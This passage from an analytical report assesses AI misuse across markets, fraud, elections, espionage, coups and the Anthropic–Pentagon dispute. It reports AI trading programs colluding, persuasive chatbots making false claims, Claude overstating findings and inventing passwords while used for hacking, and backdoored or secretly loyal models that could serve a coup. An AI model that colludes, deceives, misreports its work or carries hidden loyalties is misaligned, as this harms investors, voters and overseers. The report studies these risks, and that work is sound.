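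Investors can act alike without copying each other. In the trading experiment in *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), AI traders kept prices closer to an asset's true value than people usually do, but their results were also more alike. This similarity helps keep markets stable while the traders are right, but makes them less stable if they all make the same mistake. The traders' accuracy may also depend on who else is in the market. In *Machine Spirits* (2026), which used markets of six traders over fifty periods, the most advanced models began to follow price trends when they traded with others who did.

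The most alarming results come from an experiment much like the bank example. In *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, Fu, Xu and Ren (2026) had fifteen AI depositors decide over twelve rounds whether to withdraw their money. Nobody told them to cause trouble, and the bank would have survived if they had left their money in, yet it failed in 77% of runs across seven models. When depositors could form coalitions and bind themselves to stay, the failure rate fell to 26%.

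The 77% figure is not a forecast, because Fu and colleagues chose conditions in which the outcome would depend on the depositors' decisions. All fifteen depositors in each run of the experiment used the same model. They could not talk to each other and, in the basic version, had no deposit insurance. Still, the experiment shows that capable models can reason their way into a bank run just as people do. Market stress is the condition that matters most, but *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* points out that nobody has yet tested whether AI agents herd more under it.

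The argument's main implication for misuse is that a small amount of coordinated false information could push a fragile system into a crisis. This is plausible, but only if the system is already close to the threshold. Danielsson and Uthemann recommend that central banks set up automatic emergency lending, because officials may need hours to decide, while AI traders may need only minutes. Lending that everyone knows about in advance would remove the reason to run, as in the example. But it would also give manipulators a known trigger to aim at, which central banks would have to account for in the design.

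### Trading programs that learn to collude

Trading programs can also harm a market when nobody means them to. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market in which two programs knew an asset's true value and traded against less informed investors. Each program kept a score for every possible trade in every market situation and updated it after trading:

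new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit just made + ρ × best score available next).

Here α, set at 0.01, determines how much the program learns from one trade, and ρ, set at 0.95, determines how much weight it gives future profit. The programs first experimented at random, then increasingly chose the trade with the highest score. They could not communicate, and nobody had programmed them to cooperate.

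If both programs trade heavily on what they know, the price quickly moves towards the true value and leaves little profit for either, so they earn more, at other investors' expense, when both hold back. Across 1,000 simulated sessions in a calm market, the programs learned to hold back and made about 10% more profit than under competition, which was about three-quarters of the extra profit a perfect cartel would make.

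The programs did this by reacting to the price. After an unusually large price move, which suggested that someone had traded heavily, both programs traded heavily for about two periods. Both lost profit as a result, which in effect punished cheating. When Dou and colleagues removed the previous price from the programs' memory, the extra profit disappeared.

In markets with more random trading, the programs reached a similar result by learning badly. An unlucky heavy trade received a very low score, so the program rarely tried it again and the score stayed wrong. The program repeated a lucky trade until its score became accurate. Both programs ended up trading too cautiously, which happened to be profitable for both. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity".

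Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objected to the word "collusion", asking how there can be a secret agreement without an agreement, or wrongdoing without intent. He has a point about the word, but the effect on other investors is the same whatever we call it. The limits of the experiment are a stronger reason for caution. It simulated two simple programs, which needed at least 20 million trading periods to reach a stable pattern, and the effect weakened with more competitors. Real markets have many traders who change their methods, and the experiment does not establish that such collusion is happening in them.

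Collusion between trading programs strains the definition of misuse, because a fund that tells its program to maximise profit has not set out to harm anyone. The collusion is a side effect of the program working as intended, and other people bear the cost. But if the fund's managers notice the pattern, understand that it harms others and leave the program running because it is profitable, it becomes reasonable to call this misuse, although the program's behaviour hasn't changed. Competition law is poorly suited to such cases because investigators look for communication or shared intent, and there may be none to find.

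AI developers' own rules would not help much either. A fund can train a program like this itself, without help from a chatbot whose maker could refuse, so dealing with the collusion falls to market regulators. Such collusion makes trading more expensive and prices less accurate, and it could deepen a crash by leaving fewer willing buyers and sellers, but it would not destabilise an economy by itself.

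### Whether fraud can add up to instability

Fraud is the best documented of these harms. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center and is the first to count those that mention AI. There were 22,364 of them in 2025, with reported losses of $893 million, about 4% of the $20.9 billion reported lost to all internet crime. The average loss per AI-related complaint was about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints.

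Investment scams accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses. Criminals used AI to hold thousands of conversations at once and to fake endorsements by celebrities. Cloned voices get more publicity, but victims reported only a little over $5 million in losses to "distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble. Businesses lost about $30 million to AI-assisted scams in which criminals posed as executives or suppliers to obtain payments. That was 1% of all losses to this kind of fraud.

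The true figures are probably higher, since many victims never report a fraud and others never learn that AI was involved. The Consumer Federation of America, a campaign group, estimated that Americans lost $148.2 billion to online scams and crimes in 2025, including $6.3 billion to AI-enabled fraud (beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026)). AI's share is again about 4%, but this isn't independent confirmation, because the federation based its estimate on the FBI's data. We also don't know how many of the AI-assisted scams would have worked without AI. Nobody can calculate a trend yet, because there is only one year of official figures.

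These losses can ruin victims. People aged 60 and over reported $352 million of the AI-related total, and many have little time to earn the money back. But even $148 billion is only about 0.5% of the US economy's annual output, and it is spread across many households over a year. Wages, payments and bank lending continue, so fraud on this scale is a serious crime problem but does not destabilize the economy.

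Fraud could become destabilising if the losses were concentrated or changed how customers and banks behave. A small bank that had to reimburse thousands of customers at once might fail. If people could no longer trust a call from their bank, or banks could no longer tell customers from impostors, both might fall back on slower and more expensive ways of doing business. That damage would build gradually, and annual loss figures would understate it, because people who stop using a service out of fear don't file complaints.

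Fraud tools could also start a bank run directly. A criminal who can clone a finance director's voice to steal from one company can also clone a bank chief executive's voice to announce that withdrawals will stop on Monday. The announcement could harm every depositor at the bank if enough of them believed it, or thought that the others did.

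## Judging the threat to elections and public opinion

Someone who uses AI against an election can try to change the result or to stop people from accepting it. Changing the result requires enough votes in the right places, which gets harder as the margin widens. An attacker who wants people to reject the result may not need to change any votes, but many citizens must come to believe the election was rigged, and officials must fail to show otherwise. A result that people refuse to accept is more likely to destabilise a government than one secretly changed.

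An attacker can fake pictures or recordings, use chatbots to argue with voters one at a time, or run many accounts that pass for independent citizens.

| Method | What must happen before a result changes | What must happen before a government loses legitimacy |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated media | Persuadable voters see the fake, believe it, and vote differently or stay at home before a correction reaches them | People believe a fake about the voting or the count, and officials cannot convince them that it is false |
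| Conversation | Enough of the opponent's supporters talk to the chatbot at length, and the effect lasts until they vote | Voters learn that a chatbot was secretly steering them, and the losing side blames its defeat on this |
| False crowd | Real users notice the accounts, mistake them for public opinion and change their own votes | Many people come to think that "everyone knows" the vote was rigged, or a court decides that the campaign was too distorted for the result to stand |

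### Fabricated pictures and recordings

In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received phone calls in a fake version of President Joe Biden's voice, an incident that stood out partly because nobody repeated it. PolitiFact reported that a New Orleans street magician had made the recording in 20 minutes for $1. The political consultant who hired him faced a $6 million fine.

Sceptics draw much of their evidence from 2024. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* examined every case in WIRED magazine's collection of AI-made political content from that year's elections around the world. It found that half the cases were not deceptive, and estimated that the deceptive content would still have been cheap to produce without AI. It concluded that the demand for false stories matters more than the supply. Schneier agreed in *Deepfakes and the 2024 US Election*, adding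 that people share political material partly as a social signal.

A misleading video may need no editing. In May 2024 a video of the British MP Rachael Maskell calling for continued mass migration spread among right-wing users. Her lips seemed out of sync with her words, which made the video look AI-generated. Verdict reported that the footage was genuine but came from a 2015 rally, and that people had shared it as new. Fakes also tend to reach people whose votes they are unlikely to change. VICE reported that the Alan Turing Institute, a British research body, found only 27 pieces of AI-generated content that went viral during the 2024 European elections, mostly among people who already agreed with them.

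These counts include only the fakes that somebody noticed, and they are a better measure of how often people made fakes than of how much influence the fakes had. Daniel Schiff, a political scientist, told PolitiFact that deepfakes had seemed quite effective at stirring hostility between parties, which can matter even if no vote changes. The argument about cost is strongest for single fakes. A hoaxer can put a new caption on an old video by hand, but few campaigns could hire enough people to hold a million private conversations.

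### Persuading voters one at a time

Two large studies of such conversations appeared in Science and Nature in December 2025. In the Science paper, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults talk with one of 19 AI models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. The models ranged from small open ones to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, among the most capable at the time. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale before and after talking for about nine minutes. On average, their agreement rose by 9.4 points relative to a control group. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants retained 36–42% of the immediate effect.

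Using personal information to tailor arguments to each voter made AI less than one point more persuasive, though many people had feared this tactic. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than just telling it to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a second model to predict which of at least a dozen possible replies would work best at each turn. This raised the persuasive effect of a small model that anyone can download from about 6 points to 9, matching one version of GPT-4o. A campaign can therefore build a persuasive chatbot without the cooperation of a leading developer.

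The Nature paper, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), tested whether chatbots could change voters' support for candidates during national election campaigns, using models including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. The experiments had 2,306 participants in the United States, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), and about 1,500 in Canada and 2,100 in Poland, according to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris on policy moved Donald Trump's supporters about 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and about a third of that effect remained some 41 days later. The shifts in Canada and Poland were around 10 points.

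Bailey and Torres (2025) put the US shift at roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. David Rand, a senior author of both papers, told Scientific American that it was "not a huge effect", though larger than one would expect from advertising. However, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither interactive nor tailored messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The benefit of conversation may depend on how many facts the chatbot supplies.

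Telling a chatbot to use facts can make its claims less accurate. Across the Science experiments, 81% of the models' checkable claims were accurate. But when Hackenburg and colleagues told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, the persuasive effect reached 15.9 points and nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate. The falsehoods seem to have been a by-product of making so many claims, because telling a model to invent information did not make it more persuasive. Rand says a chatbot eventually runs out of true points and starts "grasping at straws". Lin and colleagues likewise found that accuracy did not predict persuasion, although chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more false claims in all three countries.

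Newer models can be more persuasive than skilled people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested AI against laypeople, professional canvassers and elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for them, yet AI moved opinion 4.6 points more than they did. Much of the advantage came from the volume of text AI produced. When the researchers made the AI write about as briefly and slowly as a person, it only tied with debaters who had extra coaching. The participants were also poor judges of honesty, since a higher share of inaccurate claims barely increased their sense that the other side had lied.

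In the same study, which has the longest follow-up, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, while the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A campaign would therefore have to reach people shortly before they vote or keep them talking to the AI, and nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

### Why a campaign would struggle to match the experiments

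The participants were paid volunteers, whereas voters can ignore a campaign's message, and those who care least about politics may be the easiest to persuade but the hardest to interest. Hackenburg and colleagues regard this as perhaps the most important limit on their 2025 results. Rival campaigns would also respond and could warn voters about the chatbot. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026) suggests that such warnings could work, because people who thought a chatbot was biased were harder to persuade.

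A rough calculation shows how much a chatbot's effect on an election depends on voters' attention. In the US experiment, about 1 in 25 participants switched to the chatbot's candidate, according to The Spokesman-Review. Suppose a million people vote in a state, and the trailing campaign's chatbot talks only to supporters of the leader. Each switch narrows the gap by two votes. The last column assumes that a third of the switches last a month, as a third of the shift in preferences did.

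| Gap between the candidates | Switches needed | Conversations needed on the eve of the vote | Conversations needed a month earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 15,000 | 375,000 (73% of the leader's voters) | More than the leader has voters |
| 1 point | 5,000 | 125,000 (25%) | About 370,000 (73%) |
| 0.1 point | 500 | 12,500 (2.5%) | About 37,000 (7%) |

Even with a one-point gap, a quarter of the leader's voters would have to sit through a conversation on the last day. At £30 an hour, the rate the researchers paid their debaters, 125,000 conversations of 14 minutes would cost about £875,000. A large campaign could afford that but would struggle to find enough skilled debaters. AI removes that shortage, but too few voters would still be willing to listen.

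Anyone who manipulated an established chatbot to sway voters would already have an audience. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports a Pew finding that 8% of US adults had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. If a developer, or an intruder in its systems, secretly biased the answers, that audience would be large enough to matter in a very close race. However, most people ask for plain facts, such as the date of the election, which are hard to slant. This misuse is a problem for self-regulation because the company that writes and enforces the rules might be the one breaking them.

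### False crowds

People often judge what is reasonable by what others seem to think. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025, published in *Science* in 2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn that AI could exploit this by faking a consensus. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions, need little human supervision and can work across several platforms. Older networks of fake accounts could be detected because they posted the same text at the same time. A swarm could avoid this pattern, join many communities and test thousands of messages to see which ones spread. In the most extreme case, it could spread so much doubt about courts and electoral commissions that citizens would accept a postponed election or the rejection of a certified result.

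The paper by Schroeder and colleagues is a forecast. They call the routes from swarms to political harm "conditional claims" and separate them from documented trends. They have evidence for several parts of these routes, including laboratory studies of persuasion, deepfakes in the 2024 campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States, and pro-Kremlin websites apparently designed to get their articles into the training data of AI models. They do not document a complete swarm that changed an election. In their main historical example, Russia's Internet Research Agency ran fake Twitter accounts during the 2016 US campaign, but 1% of users saw 70% of the material, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues reply that people ran that operation, which made it slow and expensive to adapt, and that it also aimed to spread distrust.

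Real operations have begun to use AI, but on a smaller scale. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped Iranian operatives who used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write almost 100 stories for small and medium-sized news outlets (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*). Some legitimate outlets published the stories. The case is evidence that AI can produce believable false authors and that a developer can catch people who misuse its own service. OpenAI could not have monitored the operatives this way if they had run an open model on their own computers.

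### Romania's annulled election

Romania is the recent case in which an online campaign came closest to stopping a transfer of power. Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate with single-digit support in most polls, won the first round of the presidential election on 24 November 2024 with about 23% of the vote. According to declassified intelligence documents, about 25,000 TikTok accounts became very active in his favour shortly before the vote, and a supporter paid influencers about $381,000. On 6 December, two days before the run-off, the Constitutional Court annulled the election.

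The court objected to undeclared funding and to the opaque use of digital technologies and artificial intelligence in the campaign. But the intelligence documents did not establish that AI had written the posts or operated the accounts. TikTok's recommendation system, which is a form of AI, probably helped the videos spread, but it does that for every popular video. The documents also did not show how many votes the campaign had changed. Georgescu also appealed to voters who were angry with the established parties, and the news site Snoop reported that one of those parties had paid for a TikTok campaign that ended up promoting him.

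The consequences of the annulment are much clearer. President Klaus Iohannis stayed on after his term expired and resigned in February 2025, the authorities barred Georgescu from the new election, and Romania had no elected successor until Nicușor Dan won in May. This was a serious constitutional crisis but not a collapse, because the state kept working and the transfer of power eventually took place under the law. Much of the damage came from the annulment itself, which many of Georgescu's supporters saw as the theft of an election. A foreign power that wanted to discredit Romanian democracy would have gained from it even if its accounts had changed very few votes.

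### The 2026 US midterms

Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, reports that American campaigns spent more than 3,000 times as much on these ads as they had in the 2024 cycle, and that 90% of the ads came from groups affiliated with the Republicans. Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, found that many ads did not disclose the use of AI, because disclosure rules vary from state to state.

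The spending did not buy victory. Democrats won control of Congress, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes some of their success to anger over AI data centres. In Texas, the Democrat James Talarico won a Senate seat despite being one of the most deepfaked candidates in the country, according to *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026). *How James Talarico’s opponents use AI to boost false claims* (Tuquero, 2026) showed that a conservative non-profit group ran several ads against him that distorted his words and positions.

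This is good evidence that AI ads do not overwhelm voters, but weak evidence that they have no effect. Nobody can rerun the Texas race without the deepfakes, and an ad that took one point from Talarico would have been undetectable in a race he won anyway. The ads were also mostly an old form of persuasion made with new tools, so they are little guide to the effects of long conversations or swarms, the methods that AI changes most. The sceptics' case from 2024 has therefore held up well for fabricated media. Their critics are right that models and their reach have grown, but have yet to identify an election that this growth decided.

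Open Measures, a group that monitors harmful content online, found in *After the Vote* (2026) that the election results raised tensions within political communities but did not lead to disruptive activity. Experts quoted in CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* (2026) thought the real harm might be deeper divisions and weaker trust. That is plausible, but one election is too short a period to show it, and trust was already falling for other reasons before AI ads existed.

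### Dismissing real evidence as fake

Convincing fakes also make it easier to deny the truth. In August 2024 Trump falsely claimed that a genuine photograph of a crowd at a Harris rally was made by AI. Legal scholars use the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage a guilty politician gains from such doubts. Walker (2026) reported in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* that by September 2026 experts were worried that voters would start to doubt what was real as well as believe fakes.

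Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested the idea in experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Politicians who dismissed a true story about a scandal as misinformation won back some support among people who had only read about it, but little among those who had seen video of it. The experiments took place before convincing AI video was common, so video may now offer less protection against false denials.

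Voters who ask a chatbot for help may not get it. Researchers at the Brennan Center for Justice, a US law and policy institute, tested six chatbots between February and August 2026. The chatbots consistently disputed election conspiracy theories, but Ahmed, who worked on the tests, writes that most could not recognise AI-generated media, even their own. Some still produced deceptive election images in October, more than two years after leading technology companies signed an accord against such content.

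The Knight Institute essay *Don't Panic Yet* argues that alarmist talk about AI and elections could itself reduce trust in democracy, and Schroeder and colleagues note that some attackers may welcome exposure because it could have the same effect. Election officials therefore need to be able to prove a result without asking anyone to trust a video. Paper ballots that observers from every party can recount provide that proof, however good the fakes become. But a recount cannot settle a dispute like Romania's, where the court objected to the campaign rather than the count.

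## Judging the threat of AI-assisted attacks on governments and seizures of power

The evidence that foreign hackers threaten governments with AI is much stronger than the evidence that someone could use it to seize power. Spies have already used AI against governments, but nobody is known to have seized power with it, so we can judge that threat only by testing the argument for it.

### Spying with the help of AI

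In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that a group it considered Chinese and state-sponsored was using its Claude model for hacking. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into "a handful" of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps. Over the next ten days, the company banned the accounts it found, warned victims and informed the authorities.

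If people did only 10–20% of the work, the same team could run five to ten times as many operations as it could by hand. The real gain was probably smaller, because the operators had to check Claude's results. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up, such as passwords that did not work.

Some security researchers doubted that Claude had worked as independently as Anthropic suggested. Others complained that the company had published none of the technical traces that would let outsiders check its account. The percentage is rough. Anthropic based it on the volume and pattern of requests, but did not explain how it turned these into a share of the work. In one of its examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes, so the human share was about 3–4% of the time. The human share would be much larger if it were measured by the importance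 of the decisions. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the story, since it argued that defenders now need models like Claude. However, it had to admit that its own safeguards had not prevented the intrusions.

The best-documented case of 2026 is one Anthropic reported in September, in which hackers used Claude in a campaign against more than 20 government, intelligence, diplomatic and defence organisations. Their activity matched that of Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western agencies attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026) notes that the company included technical indicators that other security teams could use, but not figures for how much misuse it detects overall. Non-state actors also benefit. *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (Otto,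 2026) describes another operation from the same Anthropic report, in which Chinese undergraduates produced tools for exploiting software flaws.

A potentially more serious case, with much less evidence behind it, became public on 4 December 2026. AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026) relays a New York Times report that US officials suspect hackers tied to China of using an AI tool, Artex, to breach several agencies, including sensitive networks used by the CIA and FBI. The Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches* (2026) called the systems classified. Officials and specialists mostly saw the breaches as a sign of worse to come, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China-linked Hackers Likely Breached US Agencies like FBI and CIA, Using AI* (2026). They may be right, but we can't tell from the breaches alone how much AI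 added. In 2015, long before such tools existed, the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen records on about 21.5 million people from its personnel office, a theft officials also linked to China.

None of these cases destabilised a government. Espionage can get agents killed or help an enemy win a war, but states have always spied on each other, and governments that are spied on go on collecting taxes and paying pensions. The greater danger is that an intruder who broke into a ministry's network to steal files could shut the ministry down in a crisis. As with attacks on banks, there is good evidence that AI helps intruders get in, but very little on whether it would help them cause a lasting shutdown.

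### Why a small group might no longer need followers

Someone inside a government or an AI company starts with access that a foreign hacker would have to steal. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that AI more capable than people could let a very small group, or even one person, take over an established democracy. Rulers have always needed other people to carry weapons, run ministries and keep the electricity on, and those people can refuse. On 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Legislators voted to end it within three hours. The Constitutional Court later partly credited citizens who resisted and soldiers and police who carried out orders half-heartedly.

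AI systems could replace people like those soldiers. Davidson and colleagues think this becomes most dangerous if the systems obey one leader instead of the law or the institution, if their makers have given them a hidden loyalty, or if a few people have exclusive access to the most capable models.

A plot is more likely to stay secret if it needs fewer people. Suppose it needs 100, each with a 5% chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody does is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. If AI does the work of 90 of them, the chance rises to about 60%, assuming the AI never refuses. It might refuse, but 100 copies of the same model would probably all respond in the same way, so replacing 100 soldiers with them would remove nearly all the separate chances for a refusal.

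In *How AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power*, an interview with Wiblin (2025), Davidson described three routes to power. Plotters could turn a country's existing armed forces against its government, a private group could build its own AI-controlled force, or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle the checks on his power. The elected leader needs the least new technology, because he already commands the police and the army and can begin with measures that look legal.

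### How well the argument holds up

Rulers need cooperation, but this has protected some countries much better than others. The political scientist Naunihal Singh, who studied coups in Ghana, argued that soldiers tend to join whichever side they expect to win, much as depositors withdraw their money when they expect others to. Even without AI, a small group can therefore take over a weak state by making its success look certain. AI would make a bigger difference in countries where officials can usually be relied on to refuse to take part, and these countries have had the least reason to fear a coup.

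The claim that AI can replace these people is currently the weakest part of the argument. Today's models can write software and break into networks, but they cannot guard a parliament or arrest its members, and armies still consist mostly of people. A ruler who relied on AI would also depend on the engineers who keep its data centres running. Davidson and colleagues are writing about future systems, so their case depends on how quickly AI improves. Davidson researched that question before he turned to AI-enabled coups, as Filan noted in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025).

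However, AI can be dangerous without replacing everyone. In 1989 East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 staff and well over 150,000 informants to watch some 16 million people. Much of their work was listening, reading and keeping files, which language models can already do cheaply. A government using these models could find and intimidate its opponents with far fewer employees, so fewer people could leak the plan. This makes surveillance by an elected leader a more immediate danger than a robot army.

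AI systems built to refuse unlawful orders would be a useful obstacle to a leader attempting a sudden coup, but a much weaker one against a gradual takeover by legal means. Legislatures could require this safeguard in any system the armed forces buy. But somebody has to decide what the law means, and in an emergency that is usually the leader's own lawyers. A leader who controls the legislature can also change the law before giving the order.

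Hidden loyalties are harder to assess because nobody can yet inspect a model and prove that it has none. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to misbehave only when a certain cue appeared, and found that standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. That is evidence that a developer could hide something in a model. It would be much harder to build a model that pursues one person's interests for years, in situations its makers never foresaw, without any engineer or customer noticing.

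Developers already have a mild form of exclusive access, since they use their models before releasing them. The usual objection to this concern is that rivals catch up, and in cyber ability even freely downloadable models have trailed the best ones by only months. A lead of a few months seems too short to take over a country at today's rate of progress, but it might be long enough if AI came to do most AI research and each month brought much larger advances. Competition between companies also doesn't spread access within each company, where a few executives may control what the newest model does.

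The argument therefore justifies inexpensive precautions now, but it doesn't show that an AI-enabled coup is likely soon. A successful coup would clearly meet the test for destabilising a government. It might also be very hard to reverse, because the usual way to reverse a coup is for people to stop cooperating, and AI could do the work they refuse to do.

### When the people who make the rules are the danger

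Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI developers make and enforce rules against misuse, check their systems for secret loyalties and share their best models with several outside parties. They also recommend that governments set principles for their own use of AI, supervise the leading developers more closely and buy critical systems from several independent suppliers.

The measures for companies protect the public least against the people who run those companies. A company can enforce its rules against a criminal by closing his account, but few employees have the power to close the chief executive's. A chief executive who wanted a model with a hidden loyalty to himself could choose who worked on it, limit who tested it and rewrite the policy that forbade it. Colleagues might resign or alert the press, but they would first have to find out about it.

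A government can put a company in a similar position if it is a major customer or has the power to ruin the business. The company may have sensible rules and sincere leaders, yet give way because refusing would do it too much harm. But if the company refuses, private executives are limiting what an elected government may do, which is also a problem. Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department in 2026 raised both concerns.

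### Anthropic and the Defense Department

According to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms allowed the defence department to use Claude for analysing foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, the department asked for a contract permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions, but kept the ones on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare.

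On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until the 27th to accept. He said that if it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on the 26th. The next day, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, according to Fortune's *Judge* (2026).

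The government's strongest argument was about democracy. Hegseth said that no supplier would have a veto over the military, and voters can at least remove a president who misuses it, but they cannot remove Amodei. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, also feared that the company might alter or disable Claude. He cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) adds that press reports linked this to the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael also said Anthropic had wanted the department to call the company in real time whenever the department needed an exception to the limits.

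Amodei accepted that the government makes military decisions. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law was not written for the surveillance AI makes possible. He told the department that Anthropic had no objection to the use its executive had questioned, and repeatedly offered to help the department switch suppliers.

Anthropic's limits existed only in the contract. The company could not see what the department asked Claude to do, and could not change or shut down a model once it was in use. This undermines the fear that Anthropic could interrupt an operation. But it also means the limits protected Americans from surveillance only if the department chose to respect them.

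The government's conduct also fits poorly with a fear of sabotage. In the same meeting, Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic both as essential to national security and as a danger to it. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Officials later discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model.

Anthropic sued in two courts, because the department had relied on two laws, and got opposite results.

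| | District court in California, 27 August 2026 | Appeals court in Washington, D.C., 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the law covers | The risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | The risk that "any person" may manipulate a product so that it fails to work |
| Does the company need a bad motive? | Yes, and there was no evidence of one | No |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for its public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
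| Was the procedure fair? | No, Anthropic should have had a hearing first | Yes, a prompt hearing afterwards was enough |
| Result | Anthropic won, and the court set the label aside | The government won 2–1, and the second label stayed |

The appeals court did not reject Lin's reading of the narrower law, so part of the difference is that Congress wrote the 2018 law more broadly. But the judges also disagreed about why the government had acted and how much to defer to it. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the majority's view that the president and the secretary must balance the risks. The majority also reasoned that Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training and that the department can't use an old version forever. At a hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao had called the technology "a fundamental black box", according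 to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

This is close to the worry about hidden loyalties, and it is reasonable up to a point. However, the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other model of this kind. If the inability to inspect a model were enough to exclude its maker, the department could exclude every developer. Anthropic differed from the others only in whether officials trusted it. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson warned in her dissent that the next supplier would also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the label.

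Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider on 13 October, objecting that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request and thought the ruling threatened all defence contractors (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*, 2026). The case was still open in November (Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

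Whoever wins, the department has already found other suppliers. According to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026), by September it expected to move all its classified AI work off Claude within weeks. Anthropic estimated that its refusal could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. The refusal kept its product out of uses it thought dangerous, but could not stop the government from buying a rival's model on looser terms. If every developer had refused, the limits would have been much more effective, but a few companies would have been setting military policy for the whole country. Congress could avoid both outcomes by deciding how far the government may use AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its limits would apply to whichever model the department bought, but courts and inspectors would still need to be able to find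 out whether the department obeyed them.

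## Working out whether companies have reason to restrain themselves

When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, OpenAI made its own deal within hours. Any AI company that turns down business out of caution risks losing it to a competitor, so a voluntary rule will probably last only if keeping it also serves the company's interests. Whether it does depends on how much of the damage from misuse would fall on the company, and on what its competitors do.

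### Why a company might be careful without a law

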